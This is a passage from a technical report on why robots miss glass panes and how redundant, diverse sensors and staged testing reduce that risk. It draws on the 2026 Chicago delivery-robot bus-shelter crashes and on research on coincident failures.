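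Normal operation produces little evidence about rare conditions. Suppose one glass panel in 200 is clean, slanted and close to a pale wall. A robot that missed every such panel could still detect 99.5% of the panels it passed. If it passed 200 panels a day, it would meet only one of this kind, so developers would wait about ten months for 299 encounters, the minimum for showing a miss rate below 1%.

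Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate failure estimate for each situation and weighting the estimates by how often each situation occurs. Each estimate has an uncertainty of W / (n + W), where n is the number of observations and W is usually 2 for a pass-or-fail result. After 10,000 encounters, 50 of them with the difficult panes, the uncertainty is 0.02% for ordinary glass and 3.8% for the difficult panes, a difference that a single overall rate would hide.

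Staged tests can fill this gap. A team could mount a glass pane on a turntable, set it at six angles in front of three backgrounds, and drive the robot at it at full speed with someone ready to stop it. Any run in which the robot has not detected the glass by the 1.6-metre mark counts as a miss. For each of the 18 combinations, 299 runs without a miss would show, at 95% confidence, that the chance of a miss is below 1%. At one run a minute, this would take 90 hours in total. To be 95% confident of all 18 results together, the team would need 586 such runs per combination, or 176 hours in total.

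Such tests reveal a weakness much faster than they can rule one out. If the robot misses the pane at 30° in each of the first ten runs, the team knows within ten minutes that the robot has a problem at that angle. The team can then check the raw readings to see whether the lidar received any light from the glass.

Like repeated frames, repeated runs at one pane reveal little about other panes. The team should test several kinds of glass, including coated panes and samples from the actual building, and vary the dirt and lighting. A certificate based on standard test pieces does not replace these tests.

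The staged results must be weighted by how often each situation occurs before they can describe the robot's daily work. Vaicenavicius and colleagues note that the miss rate can come from laboratory experiments and the number of obstacles from a separate source. For an office, that source could be a survey of the building. Without the survey, an average over all staged runs mostly reflects how many difficult angles the team chose. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often do not follow the distribution of conditions in the operating domain.

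Developers can also estimate the chance of meeting a type of failure that no test has shown. The classic Good–Turing method divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of tests. If four types of failure each occurred once in 5,000 varied test drives, the chance that the next drive shows a new type is about 4 in 5,000. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on this chance that remains valid even if developers check it after every test and stop once it is low enough. The paper tests the bound on records of AI coding agents, not robots. The basic method assumes that tests are a random sample of real use, which staged runs are not, though an extension allows for known differences. The bound also counts a new failure that blocks a corridor the same as one that injures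 someone.

Even if the office robot detected every panel in the staged tests, the results would not show that it meets the original limit. If one panel in 200 is of the difficult kind and the tests show only that the robot misses fewer than 1% of those, difficult panels could still cause one miss in 20,000 encounters, about 36 times the limit of 1.4 in a million. The developers could run far more tests, keep the robot's routes away from glass, or lower its speed. They could also add another sensor, which would reduce the testing needed if the two sensors rarely miss the same panel.

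## Why redundant sensors can fail together

If two sensors each miss one glass panel in 1,000, both will miss the same panel only once in a million, provided that a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely. Two lidars facing the same clean pane do not meet that condition, because neither gets enough light back. Because identical components fail on the same inputs, Hawkins and colleagues suggest using separate development teams or writing a different specification for each component. They also expect developers to look throughout the design process for common-cause failures, in which several redundant parts fail for one shared reason.

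### The chance that both sensors miss

The mathematics of sensors failing together comes from research on software. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985), Eckhardt and Lee asked how often two programs written separately to the same specification would fail on the same input. Littlewood and Miller extended the analysis to programs written by different methods in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989). The argument also works for sensors if we replace program inputs with sensing conditions, such as clean glass at 30° with a pale wall behind it.

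Let a(x) be the chance that sensor A misses an obstacle in condition x, and b(x) the same chance for sensor B. Suppose that within any one condition the two sensors miss independently, so both miss with probability a(x) × b(x). The robot meets many conditions, and its overall chance of a double miss is the average of a(x) × b(x), weighted by how often each condition occurs. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so:

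P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses) + Cov(a, b)

The covariance is positive if conditions that are hard for sensor A also tend to be hard for sensor B. It is zero if B's miss rate is the same in every condition, and negative if B does best where A does worst.

For two sensors of the same model, a(x) and b(x) are equal, so the covariance becomes a variance, which cannot be negative. Eckhardt and Lee showed that two copies of a sensor will therefore miss together more often than independence predicts, unless the sensor is equally likely to miss in every condition. Littlewood and Miller showed that two different designs can have a negative covariance and so miss together less often than independence predicts.

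### Two lidars, or a lidar and something worse

Suppose that 1% of the obstacles an office robot meets are glass, and that its lidar misses 60% of the glass and 0.1% of everything else. Out of 100,000 obstacles, it misses 600 glass ones and 99 others, or 0.7% overall. The robot stops if either of its sensors detects an obstacle, so only double misses matter. These invented figures give the following results:

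| Second sensor | Obstacles missed by both, per 100,000 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 699 | 0.7% |
| Same lidar, if all misses were independent | 5 | 0.005% |
| Same lidar, misses independent within each type of obstacle | 360 | 0.36% |
| Same lidar, the same panes defeat both | about 600 | 0.6% |
| Ultrasonic sensor that misses 5% of everything | 35 | 0.035% |

Even in the milder of the two realistic cases for a second lidar, assuming that the lidars miss obstacles independently gives a joint miss rate 72 times too low. In the formula, the product of the miss rates is only 0.005%, and the variance across the two types of obstacle adds 0.355%. The 0.6% figure is probably closer to the truth, because angle and background largely decide whether a lidar detects a pane, and both are nearly the same for two lidars on the same robot.

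Used alone, the ultrasonic sensor misses 5,000 obstacles, while the lidar misses 699. But as a second sensor alongside the lidar, it is about ten times better than another lidar, because it detects 95% of the panes that the first lidar misses. A team that chose its second sensor by comparing individual miss rates would mistakenly buy another lidar.

The result depends on how often the ultrasonic sensor misses glass. If it misses only 1% of glass and 5% of everything else, the joint miss rate drops to 11 in 100,000, below the 35 expected if the misses were independent, so the covariance is negative. But ultrasonic sensors also lose their signal when a pane is slanted. If the sensor misses half of the panes that the lidar misses, the joint miss rate rises to about 305 in 100,000, nearly as bad as with a second lidar. "Glass" is then too broad a category for the calculation, and the conditions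 have to be narrow enough (slanted glass, glass seen head-on) that the misses within each are roughly independent.

### The beta factor

Engineers often have no miss rates for separate conditions and use a single number instead. The beta-factor model, which Fleming proposed for nuclear reactors in the 1970s, assumes that a fraction β of a part's failures have a shared cause that disables every copy at once, while the rest are independent. For two copies that each fail with probability p:

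P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic systems, includes a checklist for estimating β from features such as physical separation and diversity. For sensors it gives values of up to about 10%. With β at 10%, the two lidars would both miss 0.074% of obstacles. β has to be 51% to match the 0.36% in the table and 86% to match 0.6%, so the checklist value would understate the rate of joint misses by a factor of five to eight.

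This is more a misuse of the model than a flaw in it, since the model deals with parts that break and the checklist covers matters such as cable routes and maintenance. However, the model leaves out several things that matter for missed detections. It does not let β vary with conditions, although the same two lidars would have a β near zero in a building without glass. It assumes identical parts, so it is unclear which failure rate β should multiply when one sensor is a lidar and the other is ultrasonic. With three sensors, it allows for one failing alone or all three failing from a shared cause, but not for a cause that disables just two. It also cannot represent a negative covariance, which is the best reason for choosing a different type of sensor.

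### Programs and networks that make the same mistakes

Diversity might also come from software, with two teams writing separate detection programs for the same sensor. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to one specification. The programs used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random test cases.

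Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of the tests. But there were 1,255 tests in which at least two programs failed together, roughly ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. The students had worked separately but tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the geometry, such as three points in a straight line.

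Taking a majority vote among three of the programs still cut the failure rate by a factor of 19 on average, but the reduction would have been several hundredfold if the programs had failed independently. The programmers were students working on one problem, so these figures may not apply elsewhere. The experiment does show that having separate teams write the programs is not enough to justify multiplying their failure rates together.

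Neural networks show a similar pattern. In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared the errors of image classifiers picture by picture and found that networks with quite different architectures tended to get the same pictures wrong, while the errors of networks and people overlapped little more than expected by chance. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2022), Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk found that errors became less correlated as the training methods diverged. Training on a different dataset or with a different kind of objective reduced the correlation more than repeating the same training from new random starting values.

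Both studies used ordinary photographs rather than obstacles in a robot's path, but they suggest that collecting different training pictures should help more than changing the architecture. If two networks learn from the same pictures of offices, few of which contain glass walls, both will probably detect glass poorly. Comparing the networks' outputs while the robot is running, as Patel and Jung did with four networks, can reveal an object on which they disagree, but not a glass pane that they all miss.

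### How dependence affects testing

Redundancy is attractive partly because it could reduce testing to a practical amount. If two channels fail independently, developers can test each one to a modest standard and multiply their failure probabilities. Mobileye's two-channel design for automated cars draws on this argument. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) calculated how much the reduction in testing depends on independence in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*.

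One hypothetical system has three identical lidars or radars and takes a majority vote, so it fails when at least two sensors err in the same 0.05-second measurement cycle. The target is one dangerous error in ten million hours. If each sensor just meets that target and the sensors are independent, the system's error rate is far below the target. If their errors instead have a correlation of only 0.00001, the system's error rate is about seven million times higher.

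The increase is so large because the errors are so rare. A sensor that meets the target has about a 1.4 in a trillion chance of error in any one cycle. If the sensors are independent, this chance stays the same when another sensor has just made an error, but with a correlation of 0.00001 it rises to about one in 100,000. A correlation this small still hardly matters in practice, because the system's error rate would be about 30,000 times lower than that of one sensor. Larger correlations do matter. The two lidars in the office example have a correlation of about 0.5, and at that level the formulas used by Berk and colleagues give three sensors an error rate only about a sixth lower than one sensor's.

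Berk and colleagues then worked out how long developers would have to test each sensor, without a single error, to show with 95% probability that the whole system meets the target:

| Correlation between sensors | Test time per sensor |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 40 hours |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 hours |
| 1 (always fail together) | 19.2 million hours |

These times apply only if developers already know the correlation. Berk and colleagues acknowledge that developers must still demonstrate that the correlation is low, which will probably take more testing. By a rough calculation, developers would need about 30,000 errors by the first sensor to show that a second sensor errs in fewer than one in 10,000 of those cases. In the middle row of the table, each sensor may err about once in 3,000 hours, so collecting that many errors would take tens of millions of hours, at least as long as testing without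 any redundancy.

The test times also depend on what the developers assume before the test. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed ways to reduce the driving needed to validate automated vehicles. They point out that the starting assumption in the work on redundant sensors gives extra weight to very low error rates. They recommend treating all rates as equally likely at the start, which would raise the 19.2 million hours to about 30 million. None of the methods they reviewed could fully replace road testing. They also warn that a small change to a system's design can shift its behaviour significantly. A correlation measured before a software update may therefore be wrong afterwards.

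Staged tests require less testing to measure dependence, because they use conditions in which errors are common. Suppose the office robot's developers want to show that an ultrasonic sensor misses fewer than 5% of the panes that the lidar misses. They need 59 lidar misses, with the ultrasonic sensor detecting the glass every time. If the lidar misses 60% of glass, this takes about 100 varied panes. The result would apply only to glass similar to what they tested, but it would address the largest part of the 0.7%.

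### Causes that different sensors can share

Two sensors that use different physics can still depend on the same bracket, clock or software. Possenti and colleagues propose a taxonomy that sorts the faults of cameras, lidars and radars into five categories by origin. Each category can be used as a prompt for finding common causes on the office robot:

| Category | Example of one cause affecting two sensors |
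|---|---|
| Hardware | A bad batch of lasers weakens both lidars |
| Environmental | Smoke blinds the lidar and the depth camera |
| Calibration | A technician aligns both sensors to a target that is in the wrong place |
| Software | Both sensors' readings pass through one filter that deletes small objects |
| Synergistic (a combination of causes) | Heat shifts the lidar's alignment while low sun dazzles the camera that should reveal the error |

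Replacing one lidar with an ultrasonic sensor would deal with the first two rows but not the third or fourth. If the ultrasonic sensor detects the pane but the robot's software records the echo with the wrong time or position, the wall may appear in the wrong place on the map. Each channel therefore has to be separate all the way from sensor to detection.

Possenti and colleagues found that earlier researchers gave little attention to faults that occur together. They cite a diagnosis method by Jin and colleagues that uses radar as a fault-free reference for checking the camera and lidar. This is a reasonable way to find faults in the camera and lidar, but it cannot reveal a cause that also affects the radar.

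The taxonomy comes with software that adds artificial faults to recorded data. The software has 94 routines (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar), each with four levels of severity. A tester could add faults to the camera and lidar recordings over the same few seconds and check whether the detection software still finds a pedestrian. Because the routines reproduce symptoms, such a test shows how well a robot copes with a shared failure but not how often one will happen. The taxonomy leaves out ultrasonic sensors, so a robot maker would have to add faults for those separately.

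### Two bus shelters in Chicago

In March 2026, delivery robots from two companies drove through the glass of Chicago bus shelters within two days of each other, but nobody was hurt.

The first robot, which belonged to Serve Robotics, was travelling past a shelter in the West Town neighbourhood at about 4 p.m. on 22 March. Videos described by Popular Science show it driving almost halfway past, then suddenly veering into the glass and smashing through it. (Popular Science dates the crash to Monday 23 March, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026) and later reporting place it on the Sunday.) Serve's robots mostly drive themselves, and people step in remotely when necessary. The company said all three sensor systems had missed the glass wall at the same time, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *Delivery robot apologizes in new bus shelter ad after shattering glass* (2026).

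In *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), a news article republished by GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, described a "Swiss cheese" approach with three internal sensors and multiple cameras. The name compares layers of protection to slices of cheese, each with holes that the next slice usually covers. "Usually when one fails the others catch that failure," Kashani said, calling this case unusual because all three failed.

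Redundant sensors are reassuring only if they fail in different situations. If each of three sensors missed one clean pane of glass in 20 and the misses were independent, all three would miss about one pane in 8,000. If clean glass tends to defeat all three at once, the third sensor adds very little. Serve has not published how many glass shelters its robots had passed before the crash, so an outsider cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

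Serve has also not said publicly which three sensors failed. Its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*) says that its robots in general use lidar, ultrasonic sensors and cameras in their safety systems. Those could be the three "sensor systems" in the company's statement, but Kashani counts the cameras separately from the three internal sensors. Kashani (2026), in *Building Robots in Public*, mentions a robot that tried and failed to pass through glass, again without naming a sensor.

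Other robot makers would benefit from knowing whether all three sensors relied on light. If they did, the way clean glass transmits and reflects light could explain the crash, and a sensor that uses sound might have prevented it. If one of them was ultrasonic, its failure needs another explanation, since glass reflects sound well. The sudden turn may have left too little time to stop or brought the robot towards the pane at a slant that deflected the echo, or shared software may have discarded the echo, which adding another sensor would not fix.

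The second robot belonged to Coco Robotics. At about 8:30 a.m. on 24 March, it broke through a shelter near North Larrabee Street and West North Avenue. Coco's robots carry all-round cameras and laser sensors, and a person monitors them at all times. The company had recently announced a new visual positioning system, which led to speculation online, but it told Popular Science that the cause was not related to geolocation. Carl Hansen, a vice president at Coco, later blamed muted light, which had made the glass hard for the sensors to detect, and a remote operator's decision to steer around one of the shelter's posts by going through the shelter.

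Hansen said that the crash "was not a sensor malfunction". That may well be right in the narrow sense that nothing was broken, but sensors that cannot detect a glass wall in dull weather have a functional insufficiency. The weather also seems to be an incomplete explanation. Dull light makes glass harder to detect with a camera, but a lidar supplies its own light, so the laser sensors probably missed the pane for a different reason, such as its angle or how clean it was.

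Coco's operator served as a redundant channel, but may not have been an independent one. Remote operators usually rely on video from the robot, so light that hides glass from the robot's software can also hide it from them. Coco has not said whether the operator saw the glass, but its new instruction that robots should never travel through shelters "regardless of perceived visibility" suggests that the way looked clear. Automatic braking might not have helped. Serve Robotics says its robots override a remote supervisor's command if it would cause a collision, but a robot can do this only if it has detected the obstacle.

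It was cloudy and about 2°C at the time of both crashes. Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, suspected the changing light and the reflections from the glass, but said it was hard to know. He added that winter dirt and snow make shelter glass easier to detect, and that rain can wash them off. The crashes could plausibly have had the same triggering condition, but two crashes are not enough to establish this, especially as an operator's decision contributed to one of them.

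Serve responded with software that slows its robots near bus shelters. It also said it had improved how its system interprets glass and was updating its software and next-generation hardware to make detection more reliable. At the repaired shelter, it bought an advertisement with an apology in the name of the robot, Nasir. Coco took responsibility for repair costs and gave its operators more training and clearer guidance.

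Slowing down near shelters is a sensible first step because it works even when every sensor misses the glass, but it does not help at a glass shopfront or a new shelter missing from the map. Coco's rule has a similar gap because the operator must recognise the shelter, possibly in the same dull light. Only Serve's planned changes to detection could prevent its sensors from all missing the same pane, and the company has not said whether its new hardware includes a different type of sensor.

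## Adding a sensor of a different type

Suppose the office robot's developers have recorded the raw lidar readings in front of the difficult pane and found no return from the glass. They now have a good reason to add a sensor of a different type, but there are many types, and a poor choice would leave the robot about as likely to hit the glass as before. It helps to start with the cause of the missed detection and look for a signal that this cause does not affect. The developers can then compare products that use such a signal on range, update rate, field of view and blind spots.

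### Choosing a sensor for the office robot

The lidar misses the pane because too little light returns from it. A depth camera has the same problem, so it is ruled out at the first step.

| Candidate | What happens at the pane | Main gap for this robot |
|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | Light passes through | Largely the same panes as the lidar |
| Ultrasonic sensor | Sound bounces off | Panes turned too far from the sensor |
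| Radar | Much of the signal bounces off | Slanted panes, and a coarse sense of direction |
| Thermal camera | Heat radiation from behind stops at the glass | Partitions at the same temperature as the wall beside them |
| Polarisation camera | Most light passes through, but the reflection is polarised | Panes that face the camera |
| Touch sensor | The robot makes contact | No warning before contact |

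How well a polarisation camera complements a lidar depends partly on what is behind the glass. In the experiment described earlier, the gap between the angles at which the two sensors detected the pane was only about 10°. With a pale wall close behind the glass, the lidar may detect the pane only within a degree or so of head-on, which would widen the gap to about 35°.

Touch is reliable but slow. In *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (2025), a drone uses its camera to find suspected glass, then flies up and touches it gently to check. An office robot that did this would have to slowly approach every suspected pane.

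Radar is a serious option, but different radars behave quite differently. For *FuseGrasp* (2025), a project on robots that pick up transparent objects, researchers moved two radars over a pair of glass cups. They chose the 60-gigahertz radar, which clearly showed both cups, over one working at 7.29 gigahertz. Radar is weakest at measuring direction. According to *What Limits mmWave Human-State Sensing for Robot Perception?* (2026), a typical compact radar has a beam about 14° wide. At 2.4 metres the beam is about 60 centimetres across, roughly the width of a delivery robot, so the radar can detect something ahead without showing whether there is room to pass. *GlassFormer* (2026) addresses this by combining radar with a depth camera. Where the radar measures a surface and the depth camera reports open space behind it, the software marks likely glass, and a colour image then supplies the outline.

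Suppose the developers choose ultrasonic sensors, which are cheaper. At 1.5 metres per second the robot must detect the glass at least 1.6 metres ahead, but that figure allows only 0.3 seconds between detection and braking. Ultrasonic readings are noisy, so software often averages several before reacting. The sonar ring that Zhou and colleagues built in 2017 averages five readings, and gives 14 readings a second at a range of three metres or nine a second at five metres. Waiting for five readings adds 0.36 or 0.56 seconds:

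| Setting | Distance needed, dry floor | Distance needed, wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m range, 14 readings a second | 2.1 m | 3.2 m |
| 5 m range, 9 readings a second | 2.4 m | 3.5 m |

The faster setting fails on a wet floor because the robot would need to detect the glass from beyond the sensor's range. The slower setting works on both wet and dry floors.

The field of view is harder to choose. A single sensor with a 57° cone covers the full width of a 60-centimetre robot from about half a metre ahead, but at 2.4 metres the cone is 2.6 metres wide and includes every door frame. A 20° cone avoids most of the door frames but makes slanted glass harder to detect. A smooth pane returns sound to the sensor only if the perpendicular from the sensor to the pane lies inside the cone, so a sensor with a 57° cone can detect panes turned by up to about 28°, and one with a 20° cone only those turned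 by up to 10°. The panes that the lidar misses are slanted, so a sensor with the narrow cone could easily miss them too.

A ring of sensors pointing in different directions avoids this problem, because one of them will face the pane almost directly. But Zhou and colleagues stop their robot whenever any sensor in the ring reports something closer than a set distance. If that distance were 2.4 metres, the office robot would never move, because the corridor walls are always closer. For the side sensors, the software could instead check how fast the distance shrinks. As the robot drives towards a pane turned by 30°, its distance from the glass falls by 1.3 metres per second, while its distance from a corridor wall stays the same.

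The last step is to check what both sensors could miss. Curtains and thick coats absorb sound, but the lidar detects them well. A thin chain is hard for both sensors to detect, so if the building has one across a loading bay, the developers still need another way to deal with it.

### What ultrasonic sensors achieved in experiments

Zhou and colleagues paired vision with sonar for the same reason. Their stereo camera and edge-matching software were good at finding wires and cables but could not detect glass or blank white walls, so they put nine sonars on top of a small wheeled robot, one every 40°. The robot stopped if either system detected an obstacle. They call the combination "extremely robust and reliable in practice", but they tested only the vision system, on 50 images of thin obstacles, because they considered sonar well established. It is therefore unknown how often the sonars stopped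 the robot in front of glass.

The drone built by Velmurugan and colleagues is a much better test of ultrasound, since it had no other sensor for avoiding obstacles. Their system, Saranga, uses two ultrasonic sensors and works out an obstacle's direction from the slight difference in the echo's arrival times. The echoes were weaker than the propeller noise. A foam shield between the propellers and the sensors doubled the range from one metre to two, and a neural network picked out the remaining echoes by comparing 32 consecutive measurements spanning about 0.8 seconds.

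The drone succeeded in 17 of 22 flights among transparent films, 18 of 20 in dense fog, all 20 in near darkness and 17 of 21 among thin poles. On a sparse course, its success rate fell from 100% at 1 metre per second to 82% at 1.5 and 73% at 2.

Velmurugan and colleagues also compared Saranga with an earlier method, BatDeck, using the same model of sensor. BatDeck got through a cluttered course without a collision once in 17 attempts, and Saranga 13 times in 23. BatDeck has only one forward sensor, so it cannot locate an obstacle or determine which side is clear before turning, a limitation that does not affect a robot that only needs to stop.

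None of these flights involved glass, which Velmurugan and colleagues tested only on a bench. The results show that ultrasound can guide a robot past things that cameras and lidar miss, but a success rate around 80% is far below what the office robot needs. Some of the failures were due to flying. For example, propeller noise and drifting sideways into a pole the drone had already passed would matter less for a wheeled robot.

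Hopkins and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania did test on glass. Their 280-gram drone carries a time-of-flight depth camera and one ultrasonic sensor with a range of five metres. The software looks for the bright speckle that glass produces head-on and assigns the speckle's distance to the empty area around it, so that the pane appears solid on the map. To remove clutter, the software also ignores anything in the depth image that is noticeably further away than the ultrasonic echo.

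In the table, precision is the share of detections that were correct, recall is the share of real cases detected, and overlap compares the detected area of glass with the true area (100% is a perfect match).

| Test on a single pane | Ultrasonic filter | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing behind, head-on | Off | 92% | 96% | 83% |
| Nothing behind, 5° slant | Off | 86% | 83% | 68% |
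| Objects behind, head-on | On | 92% | 80% | 75% |
| Objects behind, head-on | Off | 80% | 66% | 40% |
| Objects behind, 5° slant | On | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Objects behind, 5° slant | Off | 100% | 41% | 37% |

With objects behind the glass, the ultrasonic sensor clearly helped head-on, but at a slant of only 5° it made no difference to recall. Hopkins and colleagues explain that the objects were not directly behind the speckle in those tests, so there was little clutter for the filter to remove. A more basic reason may lie in the design, since the ultrasonic sensor cannot put glass on the map by itself. If the depth camera finds no speckle, the pane is left off the map, even when the ultrasonic sensor has measured its distance correctly.

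The same dependence appears in real buildings. Recall was 79% in a room with glass along half its walls, 62% in a glass hallway and 50% on a floor with glass around a central area. Stickers prevented speckles from forming on some panes, which is a problem because offices put stickers on glass to stop people walking into it. On the floor with the lowest recall, seven panes had objects within about 10 centimetres behind them, too close for the filter to separate from the glass.

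The office robot's developers should therefore let a short echo stop the robot without confirmation from the lidar. Requiring confirmation would make the new sensor depend on the lidar and lose the benefit of its different operating principle.

### Cameras and lidar together

*GlassGuard*, from Carnegie Mellon University, adds a camera to a lidar and relies mostly on evidence from around the glass. A neural network marks the panes in the camera image. The software then searches the lidar points in and around each marked area for upright posts and horizontal bars, which are usually the frame, and proposes a flat pane between them. It rejects the pane if its angle doesn't match the edges in the image. Otherwise, it adds the pane to the map and can use later views to confirm or remove it.

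The team drove a wheeled robot for more than an hour, covering 2.1 kilometres in nine building-scale scenes across six indoor and outdoor environments. The scenes included office partitions, frosted panels and glass doors, by day and by night. With an ordinary camera view, *GlassGuard* marked 82% of the glass at some point in the drive, compared with 61% for MonoGlass3D, a network that estimates the position of glass from a single image, and 44% for the depth-prior method of Zheng and colleagues. *GlassGuard* also produced far fewer false obstacles, with about 17 map cells wrongly marked as occupied at a time, compared with 290 for MonoGlass3D and 85 for the depth-prior method. The comparison is slightly unfair to the depth-prior method, because Zheng and colleagues designed it for depth cameras and here it ran on lidar points.

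A panoramic camera raised the total to 85%, but avoiding collisions depends more on how much nearby glass is on the map at a given moment. Within two metres of the robot, that share was 89%. These results use map cells one metre across, which is very coarse for a corridor. With half-metre cells, the nearby share fell to 81%, so about a fifth of the closest glass was missing from the map.

Some of the glass was missing from the map because the software had removed it. In tests on four of the scenes, the full system's map contained 92% of the glass within two metres. Without the steps that merge and remove panes, it contained 99%, but the number of false cells rose from 19 to 88. One of those steps, which checks panes from new viewpoints, opened gaps that typically lasted two to five frames. At the average processing time of about 0.73 seconds per frame, the gaps would last roughly 1.5 to 3.7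 seconds, long enough for the office robot to travel between 2 and 5.5 metres and reach the glass.

The experiments did not measure how often a robot reached its destination safely. The team showed examples in which the planner avoided glass when it used the system and planned a path through the glass when it didn't. The method also assumes flat, nearly vertical panes, and the lidar might not get enough data from a frameless pane. Still, a camera that detects a pane by its frame uses different evidence from a lidar that detects it by a reflection, even though both rely on light.

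### Getting more from the sensors already fitted

New software is attractive because it needs no extra hardware. TOPGN, by Weerakoon and colleagues, detects glass using the brightness of lidar returns as well as their distance. It sorts the returns into three layers: one within 20 centimetres of the lidar's own height, one above and one below. A wall is bright in all three layers, while a pane of glass is bright only in the middle one, around the point where the beam meets it head-on. The software treats such a spot as glass and draws a short barrier across it, extending one robot radius to each side.

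They tested it on a small wheeled robot in five settings, with ten runs per method in each. A run counted as a success if the robot reached its goal without hitting anything or freezing. Adding up their results gives:

| Method | Successful runs out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Flat laser scan with ordinary planning | 2 |
| GDNet, an image network for glass | 8 |
| TransLab, an image network for transparent objects | 10 |
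| Glass-SLAM, a lidar mapping method for glass | 11 |
| TOPGN | 41 |

That is a large improvement from a sensor the robot already had, and the software runs about 45 times a second on a laptop processor. However, one run in five or six still failed. Sharply curved glass caused some collisions, and in a narrow passage the barrier sometimes blocked the open half of a doorway, so the robot froze. Tilted or very thin panes can also go undetected.

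Weerakoon and colleagues offer a proof that a robot which stays clear of the barriers will avoid all nearby transparent obstacles, assuming that the nearest point of every pane produces a bright spot. If the lidar records only the stronger return from a wall behind the glass, there is no spot and no barrier. They also warn that lidars can miss obstacles closer than about 1.5 metres. The office robot has to begin reacting at 1.6 metres, which leaves very little margin.

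Zheng and colleagues instead improve a depth camera's readings with Depth Anything 3, a large neural network that estimates the shape of a scene from an ordinary colour image. Because the network was trained on so many pictures, it often places a glass door in line with its frame. It gives only relative distances, so the software must find the scale and offset that best fit the depth camera's measurements. The software calculates candidate pairs from small patches of the image and keeps the pair that best fits the whole image, assuming that most of the image is not glass.

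On the 316 images where glass had badly corrupted the depth, the average error was 17%, compared with 32% when the software fitted the scale to all the measurements at once. The method may make the depth less accurate on the other 601 images, where the camera's raw error was at most 3% on each image but the average error after correction was 5.5%. A robot that used the corrected depth everywhere would probably lose some accuracy in rooms where the camera was working well.

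The navigation test was also limited. Zheng and colleagues recorded two building lobbies with an iPhone and planned a route through one of them on both the raw and the corrected map. The route went through the glass doors on the raw map and avoided them on the corrected one, but no robot drove either route.

### When new processing counts as diversity

New software adds diversity only if it has some information about the obstacle when the old channel misses it. TOPGN can detect a pane that older software missed, because the bright spot was already in the lidar readings, but it can't detect a pane that left no trace in them. It therefore prevents some of the original misses, but the rest still happen because the lidar doesn't register the pane.

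The depth-prior method adds new evidence from the colour image, but it still takes its scale from the depth camera. When glass fills most of the view and the camera gives high-confidence distances to the room behind it, the wrong readings outnumber the right ones, and the software fits its estimate to the wrong ones. Zheng and colleagues show examples of this, and others where the network itself estimates the distance to the background. In both cases, the robot would still miss the glass.

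A different kind of sensor can have the same blind spot as the original one, as the Pennsylvania drone shows. Developers can check for this by collecting glass panes that the lidar misses and counting how many the new channel detects, as in the 59-pane test described earlier. New software that finds nearly all of them adds useful diversity for detecting glass, but if it finds only the panes that already left a bright spot, the robot still needs another sensor.

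Another argument for adding hardware is that it can protect against things nobody anticipated, such as an object missing from the description of the operating domain. Hawkins and colleagues recommend redundancy partly for this reason. TOPGN looks for a pattern typical of transparent obstacles and *GlassGuard* looks for glass, but an ultrasonic sensor responds to anything that reflects enough sound, including objects that nobody anticipated.

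For the office robot, trying the lidar software first would make sense, because a week of testing would show how many panes it recovers. Unless it recovers almost all of them, the robot should still get the ultrasonic sensors.

### Repeating the analysis after the change

The developers then have to repeat the failure analysis, as SACE requires after such a change. Hawkins and colleagues point out that many hazardous failures only become apparent once engineers know the characteristics of the actual components. The first analysis could not have covered the ultrasonic sensors because the robot did not have any. A second pass might find these:

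| New failure | How it could happen | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | A pulse from another robot arrives while the sensor is listening | Stop for an obstacle that is not there |
| False stop | The wide cone picks up a door frame | Brake in front of someone walking behind it |
| Misalignment | A knock turns a sensor by 10° | Place glass two metres away about 35 cm to one side |
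| Blocked view | The new bracket sticks out in front of an older sensor | Miss objects in that part of the view |
| Late detection | The software waits for five readings | Brake too late |
| Misplaced trust | The software treats silence as proof of free space | Drive at a person in a thick coat |

An added sensor can block another sensor's view. On the Pennsylvania drone, the mount for the ultrasonic sensor covers the lower right corner of the depth image, and Hopkins and colleagues report that this can make the software mark too large an area as glass.

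Misplaced trust is the most serious of the six because it can make the robot less safe than it was with the lidar alone. The lidar detects the person in the thick coat, but the coat returns almost no echo to the new sensor. If the software treats the missing echo as evidence that the floor is clear, it can erase the lidar's correct detection. Developers can prevent this by letting an echo add an obstacle to the map but never letting a missing echo remove one. People can also trust the sensor too much. A manager who hears that the robot now detects glass may allow it to go faster, or send it down routes that the developers had avoided.

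Fixing one failure can bring back another. Averaging five readings filters out many stray pulses, but the delay can add as much as 80 centimetres to the distance at which the robot must detect the glass. If the developers then average only two readings, false stops may return. They have to repeat the analysis after each such change until no further change is needed. Hawkins and colleagues also ask developers to record why each change is suitable, which helps if someone later thinks the delay is unnecessary and wants to remove it.

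### Cost, power and maintenance

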